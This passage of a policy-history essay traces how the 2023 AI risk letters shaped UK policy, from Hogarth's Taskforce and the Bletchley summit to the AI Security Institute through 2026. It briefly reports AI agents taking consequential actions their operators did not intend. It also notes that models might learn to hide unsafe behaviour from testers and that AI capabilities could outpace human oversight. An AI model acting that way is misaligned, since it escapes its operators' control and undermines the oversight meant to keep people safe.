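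AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more careful criticism. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that effective altruism and related ideas receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This criticism is easier to defend because it does not depend on a claim of capture. If one kind of research has been generously funded for years, a government that suddenly wants experts will find many of them in that field.

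### Were there other experts to choose from?

Hogarth's evidence to the Lords suggests the government had few alternatives. Companies were building the most advanced models, and the people who understood them could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. Anyone qualified to test such models was likely to have worked for an AI company or taken money from a funder worried about AI risk. Even the Citizens called Bengio's credentials "unparalleled".

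Lawrence, giving evidence beside him, was "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise. He had been advising it for seven years, and public money was already supporting research on trustworthy AI, including £30 million for a centre on responsible AI. The two men had different kinds of expertise in mind. Few people could examine the dangerous abilities of the newest models, but many more had studied how AI affects public services or people's rights. The shortage of specialists is a good defence of Hogarth's hiring, but it does not explain why ministers chose a subject that required them.

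The people he brought in differed in their views and backgrounds. The advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a practising GP. Rumman Chowdhury, who had served on the board of the government's data ethics centre, had joined by November. Hogarth himself told the Lords that the urgent problems were cyberattacks and biological weapons. He does not appear to have been doing the large AI companies' bidding, since he also criticised the secrecy of companies such as OpenAI about their training data and mentioned that he had once sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour.

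Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, criticised the board for having no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she doubted that AI researchers could design safeguards by themselves. Hogarth replied that he was dealing with national security first and would broaden the work later. So although the board's members held a range of opinions, they knew more about security than about AI's everyday social effects.

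An affiliation doesn't show that someone was acting on instructions, either. A researcher who accepts a grant to study AI risk probably believed in the risk beforehand, and may disagree with the funder about policy. Good evidence that effective altruists determined a decision would be a record of what they advised and of ministers changing a plan as a result. Sunak's account of his conversation with the three AI executives comes closer to this than anything published about effective altruists.

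The companies also had leverage that did not depend on friends in government. In 2023, developers could choose whether to let the Taskforce test their unreleased models, so they could limit its work by restricting access.

### When a signatory takes office

Hogarth's appointment makes it hard to separate the pause letter's influence from that of the government's advisers. The signatories wanted outside experts to check AI companies' safety work, and Hogarth later built a government team to do this. But he would probably have held the same opinions without the letter. He had been co-writing an annual report on AI since 2018, and he argued for government oversight in his own essay.

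The letter might still have helped him to get the job by bringing his views to ministers' attention. The government's announcement gives no sign of this, citing his annual report, start-ups and industry connections. But officials probably wouldn't have advertised his signature on a letter whose main demand they had rejected, so the omission proves little. The appointment does show how far attitudes had moved since April, when ministers were keeping their distance from the letter. By June, Sunak was willing to put one of its signatories in charge of a £100 million programme.

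Hogarth told the Lords that the computing power used to train AI models might grow as much as a millionfold within a decade. In the post, he concentrated on preparing the state to test the resulting models rather than pursuing a pause. He may have changed his mind about a pause, or thought it unattainable once he was working for a government that did not want one.

The extinction statement raises the same difficulty, because Bengio signed it and then joined the advisory board. Most signatories had neither a government post nor the AI executives' access to Sunak, and any effect they had on British policy came through the publicity the letters received.

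## What Sunak took from the letters and what the summit produced

Sunak used that publicity in two speeches in 2023, giving AI developers' warnings as a reason for the government to act. In the second, he read out the extinction statement. His measures matched the letters' demands much less closely. He never adopted the pause that the first letter's signatories wanted, and the Institute he founded can test unreleased AI models only if their developers agree.

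### The speeches of June and October 2023

At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak spoke mostly about what AI could do for medicine, public services and growth. He mentioned the pioneers' warnings in one sentence and concluded that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He presented safety to an audience of technology companies as part of Britain's bid for leadership rather than as a limit on their business. TechInformed's *UK makes a play to become global AI safety hub* described him as taking a more cautious line after "a few open letters". The article describes the order of events fairly but does not show what changed his tone.

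Sunak was more guarded when asked that day whether he believed there was an existential risk. Hughes (2023), in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, reported that he talked first about jobs and misuse by "bad actors". He then said that AI might have abilities its creators had not foreseen, which led to risks "that some would call existential". Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, was speaking alongside him. Sunak repeated the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war but attributed it to other people.

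On 26 October Sunak went further at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. He began with dangers that the government had described in risk assessments released for the occasion, including one by the intelligence agencies. These dangers included chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks and fraud. He turned last to the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely, and quoted the extinction statement. He immediately played this danger down, saying that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders still had to act because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were warning of it.

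His argument relied more on who had signed the extinction statement than on what it said. It would not have worked with the pause letter, which few people at the leading AI companies had signed, and he did not cite that letter in either speech. Citing it would also have forced him to explain why he had rejected a pause. The extinction statement committed him to nothing in particular, so he could quote it and still say Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

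He defended this caution by asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The pause letter's signatories had started from the same lack of understanding but concluded that developers should stop until outside experts had helped work out how to make the systems safe.

The October quotation is good evidence only that Sunak found the extinction statement useful. It does not show that the statement caused the summit, which he had announced more than four months earlier, on 7 June. When he spoke, the summit was six days away, so he had every reason to look for authoritative support, whatever had first persuaded him.

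### What the signatories asked for and what they got

The pause letter contained enough specific demands to compare with what the government and its guests agreed by the end of the summit.

| Demand | Outcome by 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Pause letter: at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No pause; governments prepared to test the more powerful models expected in 2024 |
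| New regulatory authorities for AI | None in Britain; the Institute is not a regulator |
| External audits and certification | Companies agreed to independent testing; the Institute does not certify models as safe |
| Tracking of computing power, and watermarking | No commitment in the summit's declaration |
| Liability for harm | No commitment in the summit's declaration |
| Public money for technical safety research | £100 million for the Taskforce, with more promised for the Institute |
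| Extinction statement: make the risk of extinction a global priority | 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on risks up to "catastrophic" harm |

The summit differed most from the letters on the pause. On its second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies and agreed to collaborate on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) set the Institute the goal of having its tests ready for models due for release the following year. Ministers were therefore planning around the kind of training that the pause letter's signatories wanted to stop. Musk had signed that letter, but his company xAI took part in the session.

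Public funding for safety research looks like the closest match to the letters' requests, but ministers had originally given the Taskforce its £100 million mainly to build national capability. The idea of independent testing probably also came from elsewhere. The AI Council had recommended a testing facility in April, and according to TIME, the three chief executives promised Sunak access to unreleased models when they met on 24 May. If so, he had secured the basis of the Institute's work before the extinction statement appeared.

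The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that governments should otherwise presume it dangerous. This resembles the pause letter's standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another suggestion was that governments should test models early in their training. The summary does not identify who made either suggestion, but the participants left both for later summits. They also postponed a proposal from several of them to give the companies' voluntary commitments legal force.

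The extinction statement's signatories had asked only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be made a priority, and the Bletchley Declaration came closest to granting this. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged that developers might fail to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. They resolved to study these risks together and to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

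The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or repeat the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no pause, binding rules or limits on what companies may build. The governments only encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

They did agree to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Sunak's government had put "pro-innovation" in the title of its March white paper, so the text reflects British policy from before the letters more clearly than it reflects the letters themselves. The word "catastrophic" may be a milder version of the extinction warning, chosen because 28 governments could accept it, but it is too common to trace to one source.

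Another achievement Sunak counted was an international report on the science of AI, which neither group of signatories had requested. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, gained an influential role by agreeing to lead it, but Sunak said he had modelled the report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### Extreme risks and present harms

Joe White, the British technology envoy, said the summit focused on extreme risk to avoid repeating the G7's work. The timing supports his explanation. The G7 had been discussing AI since May and published a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies two days before the summit opened.

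The G7's work may have ruled out some subjects, but it does not explain why Sunak chose extreme risks from the rest. White gave ITPro Today another reason, saying that AI presented "a new class of challenge" and that countries had to stop it from getting out of control. Both groups of signatories had expressed that worry, but by the summer of 2023 Sunak could have heard it from many other people, including the executives who visited him.

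Critics objected that the focus drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI "is not a topic of the future" and called for democratic regulation and independent oversight. In the week of the summit, President Biden took a broader approach with an executive order that dealt with bias and the displacement of workers as well as national security. According to an anonymous source, Vice President Harris's office also helped ensure that the British invited civil society leaders. Hassabis defended Sunak's choice, saying nobody should wait until "the eve of AGI" to discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence.

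The government had already decided against new AI legislation, at least at first, in its March white paper, which is evidence against any claim that the summit displaced new laws. Critics have a better case that the summit drew attention away from current harms. The governments at Bletchley mentioned bias, privacy and fairness in their declaration, but the joint programme they agreed was for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In the chair's summary, officials noted participants' calls to address current harms with the same energy and urgency as future ones.

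### An institute without legal powers

Sunak launched the Institute on 2 November as the permanent successor to the Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The Institute would test advanced models, conduct safety research and share information with governments, companies and researchers. Its early tests would cover four areas: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk of people losing control of AI.

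In her foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into action. She did not mention either letter. The foreword is not strong evidence of what moved ministers in the spring, because it was written seven months later, but it fits the view that new AI models alarmed both the government and the letters' signatories.

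Ministers promised to keep funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided that the Institute still needed it. They also said the Institute would not regulate companies, decide whether they could release a model, or declare any system safe.

The companies' promise of "early or priority access" was vague. TIME reports that Downing Street had agreed the wording with them but not the technical details, and that a small team was still trying to work out what it meant after Sunak announced it. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can examine a model more deeply than by asking it questions, but can also copy it. The companies refused. They had spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have encouraged other governments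 to ask.

Officials dropped the request once they realised they could do most of the testing they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. Some privately admitted they should never have asked. They cared more about keeping the companies cooperative than winning the argument, because the Institute could do little without access.

The Institute tests models on the companies' computers, and a company that could watch the tests might learn to make a model hide unsafe behaviour. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers keep classified information out of the models and use harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

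In November 2024, the Institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described the rest of the method in *Our First Year*. The Institute uses automated tests to ask a model hundreds of questions, and then experts in a particular threat probe it by hand. In some studies, researchers also compare how well people complete a potentially harmful task with and without AI. The Institute had tested 16 models this way. TIME counted at least three that it had tested before release.

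All this gives ministers information, but no power to make a company act on it. In early 2025 TIME found that the Institute often kept confidential both its results and whether companies had responded to them. More encouragingly, the think tank CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed. The article's author held a Google policy fellowship. OpenAI also chose to cooperate, so the case does not show what would happen if a developer refused.

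### What lasted after Sunak left office

Sunak lost the general election in the summer of 2024 to the Labour Party, which had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government kept the Institute and by November was planning to give it a basis in law. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan as a way to secure the "power and independence" the Institute needed.

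In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute would no longer study bias and would form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the change as continuity, saying in a written statement published by the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

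Kyle was only partly right, since the Institute's founding plan had included effects on society, including bias, as one of its four areas. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told Meyer that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. Rachovitsa goes further in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, arguing that the British and American institutes now deal only with security. Meyer likewise thought the Institute had stopped focusing on AI that might escape human control.

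Later events support the criticism about bias but not the one about control. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament as minister for AI in September 2026 that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend. The Institute itself had reported one of the incidents. The renaming therefore removed from the agenda much of what the summit's critics had wanted the government to study, but kept the danger closest to the letters' warnings.

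The promised law has not followed. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) found that ministers had instead put AI measures into reforms of particular sectors, an approach similar to the one in the 2023 white paper.

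That October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported the same month that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Sunak preferred testing before legislation, and that approach has so far outlasted his government, either because his successors share his view or because they have not settled on an alternative.

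The Institute has grown in standing. It employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and CEPA reports that it has evaluated over 30 frontier models. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, and the Institute was the only organisation outside the United States allowed to assess the model's safety. Within a week, the Institute warned publicly that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. According to CEPA, however, the Institute still cannot impose decisions on companies.

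The AI Security Institute also has support from more than one party. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a speaker from the party that founded the Institute called it something Britain was doing well and noted that the Labour government had kept it. The Institute has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

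Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by the autumn of 2026, described the danger in stronger terms than Sunak had. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the Institute's view that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though the Institute was not certain of this. He also said that AI able to build better AI without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Sunak had made a similar case using a public statement by AI developers and scientists, but Burnham could rely on the government's own researchers.

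Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. He may find agreement harder to reach than Sunak did. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden, but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.
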